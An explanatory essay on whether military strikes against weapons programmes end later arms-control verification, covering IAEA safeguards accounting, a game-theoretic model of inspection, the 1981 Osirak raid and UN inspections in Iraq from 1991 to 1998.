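# Whether military strikes on weapons programmes foreclose later arms-control verification

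## How weapons inspections work and how a strike could end them

The question is whether a military strike on a weapons programme prevents later arms-control verification in the target country. Verification means using inspections, measurements and other evidence to check whether a state is keeping a commitment to limit or give up a weapon. Governments have bombed or sabotaged suspected weapons sites in Iraq, Syria, Iran and Sudan, usually to stop or delay a programme they feared. Some of those sites were under inspection at the time. A strike may therefore both set a programme back and remove the inspectors and instruments that would have detected its revival. Proposals to attack data centres that train advanced AI models have since raised the same question.

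The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the ban on chemical weapons, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected and disarmed Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. Nuclear inspections are the clearest example of how this works, because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and identify them by their radiation.

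### Declaration, baseline and continuity

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the rules in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition), the state first submits a declaration describing each facility, including its layout, the quantity and form of its nuclear material, and the route the material takes through it. For a new plant, the state must start providing this information as soon as it decides to build.

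Inspectors then establish a baseline, a verified inventory they can use to check every later declaration. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to a laboratory in Austria. They also wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton cloth. Particles on the cloth, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across, can show what material workers have handled in a room and how enriched it was. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Agency can compare later samples from the same place with these results.

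Inspectors cannot stay beside every container all year, so between visits they rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are and what anyone has done with them. Simple seals carry unique markings and break when somebody opens the container. Electronic seals run a fibre-optic loop through the lid and log each opening. Cameras cover the room, and radiation detectors register material that passes a doorway. If the state agrees, the instruments send their data to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

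When a camera stops recording or a seal breaks, inspectors have no proof that anyone removed material, but they have to measure it again. If the material is still in place and the state lets inspectors in, they can check it against their earlier count, and the gap does little lasting harm. A gap in monitoring production is worse, because inspectors have no earlier count of the machines a factory made during that time.

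How often inspectors need to check a state's nuclear material depends on how quickly the state could use diverted material in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would need three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power stations.

### The material balance

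The arithmetic behind the accounts fits on one line:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be in the plant. The closing inventory is the amount the operator measures there, and inspectors check that measurement. For example, a hypothetical fuel plant that handles low-enriched uranium opens the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 500 and ships 480, so its book inventory is 1,020. At the end of the year the operator measures 1,017, which leaves three kilograms unaccounted for.

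Nuclear material that seems to be missing from a plant's accounts has probably not been stolen, because powder and liquid cling to equipment and every measurement carries an error. When a uranium fabrication plant closes its balance, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, which is about 3 kilograms on roughly 1,000. For whole items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the count should be exactly zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. The Agency is concerned about far larger amounts than 3 kilograms. Its "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium and 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium.

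Suppose a bomb hits the plant's store. When inspectors return, they can measure only 700 kilograms. The other 320 may be under the rubble, may have blown away as dust, or may have been taken away by lorry the night before. The operator records the 320 kilograms as a loss. Losses count as removals, so the equation still gives zero, but that zero no longer shows that nothing was diverted. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners", after the initials of material unaccounted for, for discards, transfers to waste and losses. Unless inspectors verify these entries, a diverter can use them to bring the balance to any figure. Digging out the debris would only partly solve the problem, because the material in it would be hard to measure accurately. The Agency expects a measurement error of 25 per cent for stored waste. If contaminated debris is no easier to measure, the error on 320 kilograms is 80 kilograms,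 which is more than a significant quantity.

These checks test whether a state's declaration is correct, which inspectors can do by working through a finite list of sites at addresses the state has given them. It is much harder to establish that the declaration is complete, because inspectors would have to show that no undeclared workshop exists anywhere in the country, and no number of visits can prove that. IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared sites until undeclared material and activities were discovered in the early 1990s. The Agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even so, it offers only "credible" assurance, not absolute assurance. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the Agency, counts hundreds of inspections in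 Iran each year, yet a finding that Iran's declarations are both correct and complete would be the first since 2002.

Checking that a state's declaration is correct still helps inspectors judge whether it is complete. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium. While inspectors can account for all the declared uranium, a state that wants to cheat has to mine or import a second supply and process it in secret, and each step is another chance of discovery. If inspectors lose track of a declared stock, the state can use it to supply the hidden plant.

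### The foreclosure argument

The argument that strikes foreclose verification rests on these mechanics. Days after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Grajewski (2025) argued in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran* that this consequence was the collapse of IAEA monitoring, not the damage to the plants. A commentary in The Dispatch, an American magazine, credits the operation with real achievements but accepts that the loss of cooperation makes it harder to find Iran's uranium and detect any rebuilding.

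Inspections depend on consent. Inspectors are civilians who enter a country because its government lets them in. The government has a legal duty to admit them, but the Agency has neither the mandate nor the means to enforce compliance, as Darya Dolzikova explains in *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. If a government refuses, the Agency's board, which consists of member states, can find it in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. Inspections also need an intact baseline because, as the example of the invented fuel plant shows, the equation requires a trustworthy opening inventory.

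A strike hits the buildings that hold the inventory inspectors need to check. It also gives the government a grievance, and perhaps a pretext, for keeping inspectors out.

Without inspectors, an attacker can still watch from outside using national technical means, its own satellites and signals intelligence, which need no consent from the country being observed. These work well for things that are large, slow and outdoors, but badly for the contents of a building and worse for the contents of a tunnel. Satellite pictures of the Fordow enrichment site, taken during the June war, showed lorries and bulldozers at the tunnel entrances. Analysts thought the crews were bringing in earth to seal the tunnels, but Grajewski reports that other, unidentified lorries might have been moving uranium. In her view, only inspectors could determine the state of the underground halls.

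If a strike ends inspections, reconstitution, the rebuilding of the programme, becomes harder to detect. The practical measure compares breakout time, which a state needs to produce a weapon once it decides to, with detection lag, the delay before others notice that it has started. A strike may lengthen both, and the outcome depends on which grows more.

Stated this way, the argument is sound, but it shows only that a strike tends to make detection harder, not that it makes verification impossible. A government may refuse inspectors for a month and then readmit them, or a bomb may destroy a plant and leave the stores untouched. The effect of a strike on inspection is the difference between the inspections that followed it and those that would have continued without it, which may themselves have been poor.

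### Four channels

A strike can damage inspections in several ways, which differ in how long the damage lasts and what would repair it.

A strike's most obvious effect on inspections is physical. Inspectors leave because they might be killed, and blast and fire destroy cameras, detectors, seals and paper records. Rauf recounts that the inspectors who were in Iran when the bombing began moved to a UN compound in Tehran and then left the country. Anyone who returns to a bombed site has to deal with unexploded bombs and with uranium hexafluoride, the toxic and corrosive compound that enrichment plants process. Recovery takes time and money, but is possible with a willing government and a competent inspectorate.

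A strike can also disrupt accounting by causing inspectors to lose track of nuclear material. An explosion can bury it, scatter it or turn it to aerosol. The owner may also move it, even before an attack, because a credible threat gives a government good reason to disperse its most valuable stocks and keep their location secret, including from inspectors. Rauf points out, however, that the IAEA still holds its baseline figures from the weeks before the strikes on Iran, including a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors can match any cylinders they find to these records and work out how much of Iran's uranium is still missing.

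A state can withdraw consent to inspections even when the monitoring cameras are undamaged, for example by passing a law or no longer issuing visas to inspectors. The safeguards agreement usually remains in force on paper while the government decides case by case which requests to grant. Consent is also the channel most open to bargaining. Iran reportedly asked for a guarantee against further attack and for acceptance of its enrichment before it would restore full cooperation, so it was bargaining with access it already owed under its treaty. That weakens the principle of inspection, but it also means that a state may restore consent in exchange for concessions, provided it still has a programme to bargain with.

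A strike on an inspected site can end inspections if the government concludes that its declarations gave its enemies a list of targets. A declaration contains the layout of a facility and the location of the material, which a military planner would also want. RUSI's commentary warns that other states, too, may learn from Iran's experience that openness does not prevent attack and may help an adversary to find targets or to justify hitting them. That account does not show that IAEA data was used to target the strikes. Israel cited its own intelligence as its reason for striking, and the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, dismissed the allegation as an "absurd narrative", according to the broadcaster Iran International. But a government that believes the allegation can shut inspectors out even if it is false, and the belief can spread to countries that have not been bombed.

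### Why good inspection can expose a state to attack

The fear that inspections will help an adversary choose targets predates the strikes on Iran. Coe and Vaynman (2019) develop a formal theory of it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where they ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. The problem, in their account, is that inspections reveal more than whether the state is complying.

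Their model has two states. B may arm. A may monitor B, and may also choose a costly response, which covers everything from counter-arming to limited strikes and invasion. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, in which case everyone learns of it. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. That probability is lower while B stays closed and A relies on its own intelligence, and higher once B admits inspectors. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

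δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the value that the agreement saves by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, which A can offer B as a reward for compliance. G is how much better B's prospects are once it is newly armed than if A catches and punishes it. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future. The left side is therefore the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

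Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 and that τ is 0.2 with satellites and spies alone. The term in square brackets is then 0.28. If inspectors on the ground raise τ to 0.9, the term rises to 0.91, and the same reward deters more than three times as strongly.

Openness may also improve A's prospects in a war, since inspectors may recruit sources, notice weaknesses or, in the paper's words, "gather targeting intelligence for limited strikes". So τ has a minimum, below which B would cheat, and a maximum, above which A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these limits the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both states. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always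 reach some agreement.

The limits of inspection depend on what inspectors have to see. Plants that make bomb material are few, large and slow, and civilians can run them. Turning that material into a weapon is a small, quick job that may be done at any of several military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases.

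They also test the theory on older cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspection. Britain opposed such inspection partly because its stocks of war material were so low that revealing them would have destroyed the credibility of its guarantee to France. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time and settled for narrower ones, with a sensor at a factory that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the details of permitted ones. Another remedy, in principle, is a neutral inspectorate that reports only on compliance. This works as long as the inspected state believes the inspectorate is neutral, and the reported penetration of UNSCOM by American intelligence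 shows how a government can lose that belief.

These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure prevents agreements. They are less direct evidence of what happens after a strike, and the model provides none. In the model, conflict ends the game, so there are no later inspections to lose. The only unknown is whether B has secretly tried to arm, so B learns nothing about A from being bombed. The targeting channel therefore needs a further assumption, which is reasonable, that a strike changes what governments believe about how an enemy will use their openness. If it holds, the ceiling on the access a government will accept falls. The floor, the least access that verification requires, may rise at the same time, because finding dispersed material takes more intrusive access than checking material in a known store. Grajewski says that Iran's damaged sites and scattered stocks call for more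 access than before. A strike may therefore leave no room between floor and ceiling for an agreement that was possible before it.

### Objections

Defenders of strikes can reply that inspections were often failing already. *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, records that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed the Agency's surveillance equipment in June 2022. Inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's centrifuges well before the strikes, and an attacker cannot be blamed for what was lost before it attacked. But inspectors had verified Iran's stocks of nuclear material only days before the strikes. The objection therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of inspection, including whether those still in place would have lasted.

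Force can also impose inspection. After the First World War, the Allies supervised German disarmament so closely that Britain and France both thought it had worked, according to Coe and Vaynman's reading of the archives. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Saddam Hussein's weapons, had the access it needed at modest cost, despite an insurgency. Inspectors no longer needed either country's consent because both had been defeated in war, and Iraq's government had also fallen. A night of air strikes leaves the government in power and in control of access to its sites. Whether anything short of defeat can produce the same access is a historical question.

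The last objection is that a destroyed programme needs less watching. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, if bombs wreck the plants, λ falls, cheating brings less benefit, and the minimum inspection required falls, so satellites might suffice where inspectors were once essential. This is persuasive where the programme consisted of one large installation that would take years to rebuild in the open, but weaker where the valuable parts are portable. Grajewski distinguishes damaging infrastructure from eliminating a capability, and she notes that bombs do not destroy knowledge or material that the owner has already moved. She thought that careful rebuilding in Iran might take several years, but that a rush for a weapon with surviving material and expertise might succeed within months.

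## Osirak, 1981: an inspected reactor destroyed and a hidden programme after it

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s attacked the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, south-east of Baghdad. In less than two minutes they wrecked Osirak, a French-built research reactor that Iraq called Tammuz 1. The reactor had never run, but Israeli intelligence expected it to start between July and November that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, told critics that the raid had prevented another Holocaust. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) recounts how his decision began the Begin doctrine, which holds that Israel will not let states that seek its elimination develop weapons of mass destruction.

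Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors had checked the reactor's fuel less than five months before the raid. The inspectors returned to Tuwaitha eleven days after it, had accounted for all the fuel by November, and were still inspecting in Iraq shortly before the Gulf War of 1991. During the 1980s Iraq also built a large secret uranium enrichment programme, which the inspectors did not find.

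### How Osirak could have made plutonium

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to sell a research reactor cooled by a pool of ordinary water, with a smaller one beside it. Reiter (2005) reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

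*Safeguards and Tamuz* (Gruemm, 1981), written by the head of the IAEA's safeguards department a few months after the raid, describes two routes to a bomb from such a reactor. One was for Iraq to take the fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 per cent. But the paper points out that France had delivered only about 12 kilograms, and the Agency's significant quantity is 25 kilograms.

The other route was to make plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Osirak's fuel contained so little uranium-238 that it would have produced almost no plutonium, so Iraq would have had to add natural or depleted uranium to the reactor. According to Gruemm, the most productive method was to remove the parts that reflect neutrons back into the core, place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel, and surround the core with a uranium blanket. Iraq would then have had to extract the plutonium chemically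 behind heavy shielding.

Estimates of the yield differed widely. The table lists the ones Reiter collected and Gruemm's own. The last column divides 8 kilograms, the Agency's significant quantity for plutonium, by each estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
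| French estimate | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli estimate | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket | 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Gruemm, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |

The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years for a single warhead. All these estimates assume that Iraq evaded inspection, and the shortest also assume that it used the blanket, which was the hardest part to hide. The CIA strongly believed that Iraq would have difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

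### What inspectors and technicians would have seen

Anyone at the edge of the pool could see the core through the water. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool, each rod about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. The reactor would also have used up several cores of fuel a year, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have seen the orders rise.

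The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once Iraq held more than 25 kilograms of fresh fuel, and later to install tamper-proof cameras to cover the time between visits. Under an agreement that ran until 1989, French technicians would have been stationed at the reactor and filed daily reports. France also wanted to switch Iraq to Caramel, a fuel enriched to only about 7 per cent, which is too low for direct use in a bomb.

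Much of this was still a plan in June 1981. Iraq and the Agency had not yet drawn up the detailed inspection rules for the reactor, and no cameras were in place. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after an Iranian air raid in September 1980. When they returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a wartime blackout, partly by torchlight, but still accounted for all the fuel.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, criticised the safeguards system before the US Congress. According to the abstract of his *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, he complained that the Agency had to give notice of visits, that its authority was limited, and that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Gruemm answered that Richter had never been to Iraq and had left out the large, visible changes that plutonium production would have required. Gruemm was defending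 his own department, but his argument rests on the reactor's design and French control of the fuel, so it would hold even if Iraq had been obstructive.

Iraq could also have waited until it had what it needed and then expelled everyone. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman warned of this, noting that any state may leave the treaty at three months' notice, and Gruemm conceded that detection deters only if punishment follows. But Iraq would then have had a reactor with no new fuel. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Reiter quotes, thought the small amount of fuel France allowed would have stopped any such attempt at the outset.

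### Inspection after the raid

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted unanimously twelve days after the raid, condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Even the United States voted for it, according to the Council's voting record. In September the IAEA's General Conference suspended all assistance to Israel. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* noted with concern that Israel refused to comply with the Council's demands.

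The Agency had meanwhile sent inspectors back to Tuwaitha. On 18 June they could not enter the wrecked building because it still contained unexploded bombs. In November, after Iraq had cleared the bombs, two inspectors counted 39 French fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which matched the counts of June 1980 and January 1981. They also checked the fuel of an older Soviet-built reactor and the stores of natural and depleted uranium. The NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarises a British telegram from Baghdad that confirms the inspectors had unrestricted access. It also mentions slow talks with France about a replacement reactor and the additional safeguards it would need.

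Inspectors could still account for Osirak's fuel after the raid because the core held none and most of the assemblies were in the pool of the small reactor next door, which the bombs had missed. They could check the assemblies one by one against their earlier list. Had Israel waited until Osirak was running, the bombs might have scattered radioactive fuel and made the count far harder.

Iraq also had a reason to let inspectors in. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run the weapons programme, is said to have persuaded Saddam to stay in the treaty because leaving would confirm Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he reportedly advised. As long as inspectors came, they could report that Osirak was in ruins.

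### The enrichment programme

Saddam had imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Three months after the raid, he brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whose accounts Reiter cites, the nuclear programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

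Hamza is an unreliable witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who later ran the programme, called him a professional liar, and the former inspector David Albright, who had written with him, concluded that he exaggerated. The later figures have better support. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, drew on the UN inspections after the Gulf War and estimated 7,000 scientists, 20,000 workers and a total value of $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. There is no similar evidence to check the starting figures, which make the growth look so steep.

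Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them past strong magnets, which bend the path of the lighter uranium-235 more than that of uranium-238, so separate collectors can catch the two isotopes. The process is slow and a single pass does not yield bomb material, but it requires no reactor and no foreign fuel. Work began at Tuwaitha itself in 1982, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that new buildings there held research on gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method. Iraq also tried chemical enrichment, and the Federation of American Scientists describes a deliberate effort to rely less on foreign suppliers.

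Later in the decade Iraq turned to gas centrifuges, using technology from West Germany. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought they would be ready by 1993 or 1994 and would then produce 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. Iraq also began a secret project to build a plutonium reactor in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, but it never got beyond theoretical studies.

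The money did not make the programme efficient. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the date. A reorganisation under Kamil and purchases abroad then brought some progress. She judges that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

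### Whether the raid bought time

The fullest study of the question is the same scholar's *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011). Using several new Iraqi sources, she found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of a weapon. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, quote her conclusion that the most important result was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need for a later, uninspected reactor, not to supply plutonium for a weapon.

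Reiter is more critical of the raid, arguing that it did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb because inspectors and the French would have stopped plutonium production at Osirak anyway. Even with enough plutonium, Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by 1991, since its scientists had not yet solved problems such as how to make the shaped explosives that compress the core.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter examines, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq into enrichment, where it met obstacles it could not overcome. In his thesis, *Israel's Attack On OSIRAQ*, the American analyst Peter Ford estimates that the raid set Iraq back at least five to ten years, but he also thinks it hardened Iraq's desire for a weapon. The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel’s Bombing of Iraq’s Osirak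 Reactor* (2025) reports that Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots and later head of Israeli military intelligence, cited the mission in June 2025 when he defended Israel's war on Iran.

Enrichment was harder, as Braut-Hegghammer accepts. But the claim of a five-to-ten-year delay assumes that Osirak would otherwise have produced enough plutonium for a bomb in the 1980s. Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate. With a more realistic yield, and with France able to cut off the fuel, Iraq probably could not have used the plutonium route for long without being caught. The raid did close that route for good, however, and spared Israel from relying on France's willingness to act.

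Iraq might have started a secret programme even if Israel had left the reactor alone. Saddam was interested in the bomb before the raid, and effective inspection at Osirak would have given him a reason to work elsewhere. According to Hamza, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation, though he wrote his report on this only in 1995, after inspectors had found the machines. But Braut-Hegghammer's article, as quoted by Iranians.global, describes the effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized".

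Reiter accepts that successful inspection might eventually have driven Iraq to hide a programme, but thinks the raid made it do so sooner. Jafar's return within three months, and what Saddam told him, support that view. The size of the later programme is weaker evidence, because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and had other reasons to want a deterrent. The raid probably led Iraq to start the secret programme earlier and pursue it with more determination, but nobody can say how much of the $10 billion Iraq would have spent without the raid.

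### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

Iraq would have needed between six months and many years to produce enough plutonium for one weapon at Osirak, and inspectors were due every fortnight. The later enrichment programme was slower, but it ran for about nine years before anyone outside Iraq understood its scale. UN inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was by then 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The raid may well have lengthened Iraq's breakout time, but the detection lag grew from weeks to most of a decade.

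Formal inspections continued throughout. The London Review of Books (1991) mentions that the IAEA reported findings from a visit in the November before the Gulf War. Its inspectors correctly counted the declared fuel while Iraq developed enrichment machines in other buildings at the same research centre. Safeguards still concentrated on declared sites, and inspectors did not have to account for yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that mines sell, until it was purified. Iraq showed them its store as a courtesy in November 1981, and later built up a separate, secret supply from its own mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger.

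Those rules predated the raid, so Israel did not create the blind spot. But the bombing gave Iraq a reason to use it and removed people who might have noticed hidden work. Hundreds of foreign technicians had worked at the reactor, by one estimate, but only Italian experts remained by December 1981, according to the British telegram. Outsiders also had less reason to look, since the reactor that had worried them was visibly destroyed. Braut-Hegghammer's brief warns that an attack can create a false sense of security in this way.

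After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to turn its safeguarded highly enriched uranium into a weapon, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraqi scientists planned to enrich a further 14 kilograms of less pure material and combine it with the 12 kilograms that France had supplied in 1980, which inspectors had found intact at Tuwaitha after the Israeli raid. Together, the two amounts came close to the Agency's significant quantity. The scientists had not solved the remaining technical problems when the war began.

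## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: the creation and end of UNSCOM

The Gulf War of 1991 is the strongest case against the argument that strikes foreclose verification. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq for 43 days, and the ceasefire terms then gave UN inspectors more access than Iraq had ever allowed. The inspectors found and dismantled most of what the bombs had missed. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again, for four nights, and UN disarmament inspectors stayed out of the country for almost four years. While they were away, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

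### What the bombs missed in 1991

After Osirak, Iraq had hidden its enrichment work so well that the coalition knew of few nuclear targets. The coalition's target list of 16 January 1991, the eve of the air campaign, contained only two nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors later found more than 20 sites involved in the nuclear programme and classed 16 of them as main facilities. Bombing had damaged three. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the audit office of the US Congress, puts that at less than 15 per cent of the sites identified and concludes that the programme survived virtually intact.

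Wartime assessments rated 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical targets (76 per cent) as fully destroyed, the highest share for any type of target. But the planners had drawn up the target list without knowing about most of the nuclear programme, so this result was poor evidence of how much of the programme was left. The situation was similar for chemical and biological weapons.

| Programme | What American planners knew or suspected | Damage from the bombing | What came to light later |
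|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2 sites on the first target list | 3 facilities | more than 20 sites |
| Chemical | 10 locations linked to chemical or biological weapons, as of September 1990 | about 75 per cent of production and filling capacity | inspections at more than 60 locations; 150,000 munitions that Iraq still held |
| Biological | some laboratories, suspected factories and refrigerated bunkers | the known research centres and most of the bunkers | a production programme that Iraq hid until 1995 |

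Some sites escaped attack because they looked ordinary. In October 1991 a Pentagon spokesman said the coalition had not attacked Furat, near Baghdad, because it had mistaken the site for a general industrial facility (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Iraq had built Furat to make centrifuges. A later CIA paper, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*, says the site was an empty shell at the time of the war but could have housed a small enrichment plant. The coalition also did not attack Rashidiya, where Iraqi scientists were developing the centrifuges, and its planners did not know that a depot at Khamisiyah held chemical weapons.

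### Inspection as a condition of the ceasefire

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created UNSCOM for the rest. Sanctions on Iraq's oil exports would continue until it complied. Monitoring plans that the Council approved later that year gave inspectors far broader powers than ordinary safeguards did. They could visit any site at any time, read any document and question anyone.

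Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost the war. The GAO acknowledges that the air campaign helped win the war and push Saddam Hussein into accepting inspectors, so it led indirectly to the disarmament that the bombs had failed to achieve. The Pentagon's final report on the war, *FinalReport Overview*, likewise calls victory "the prerequisite" for the inspections.

Iraq resisted the inspectors from the start. It removed machine tools for making centrifuges from buildings to keep them out of the inspectors' hands, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). At Salman Pak, a germ-warfare laboratory that Iraq had described as a civilian food-testing laboratory, piles of unexploded ammunition delayed the first inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Lethal Ambition* adds that Iraq claimed to have stopped research there shortly before the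 Gulf crisis for fear of being bombed. A former inspector, writing on exportcontrols.info, recalls that uncovering the main parts of the nuclear programme alone took many years and many reassessments.

The best summary of what the inspectors achieved is *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), which presents the findings of a panel of experts that met early that year under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN. The panel reported that the IAEA had finished most of its destruction work by the end of 1992 and had removed all of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994. This material was mainly reactor fuel of the kind Iraq had tried to turn into a bomb in 1990. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over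 600 tonnes of chemical agent, and had ordered the destruction of Al Hakam, the main declared factory for biological weapons. The panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes no longer existed.

UNSCOM's disarmament teams tried to establish what Iraq had made and what had become of it. Its monitoring teams used cameras, sensors and regular visits to watch factories and laboratories that could serve a new programme, and did not search for old weapons. UNSCOM had expected to finish disarmament before relying on monitoring, but Iraq's declarations were incomplete, so both continued at the same time. In 1998, Iraq obstructed the two kinds of work to very different degrees.

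### Muthanna and the munitions nobody could count

Muthanna, near Samarra, was Iraq's main plant for developing and producing chemical weapons. Coalition aircraft bombed it in 1991, and UNSCOM later found evidence that the bombs had released chemical agent there. The bombing also made it harder to account for Iraq's weapons. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions, most of them empty, at Muthanna and other stores. In its last full report, of January 1999, UNSCOM accepted most of this claim based on documents and debris, but explained that the bomb damage had made a count impossible. One bunker at Muthanna had held about 2,500 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent. The inspectors judged it too dangerous to clear and sealed it, so nobody knows exactly how many rockets survived.

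As at the hypothetical fuel plant, the bombing caused a large loss that inspectors could only estimate, but Iraq itself did more to make its weapons hard to account for. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, contrary to Resolution 687, and afterwards could not or would not prove what it had done. UNSCOM's staff had to dig for the remains. For missiles that Iraq had tried to build itself, they compared the estimated weight of the missing engine parts with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq showed them, and the two roughly matched. They never found the remains of 50 conventional warheads that Iraq claimed to have destroyed.

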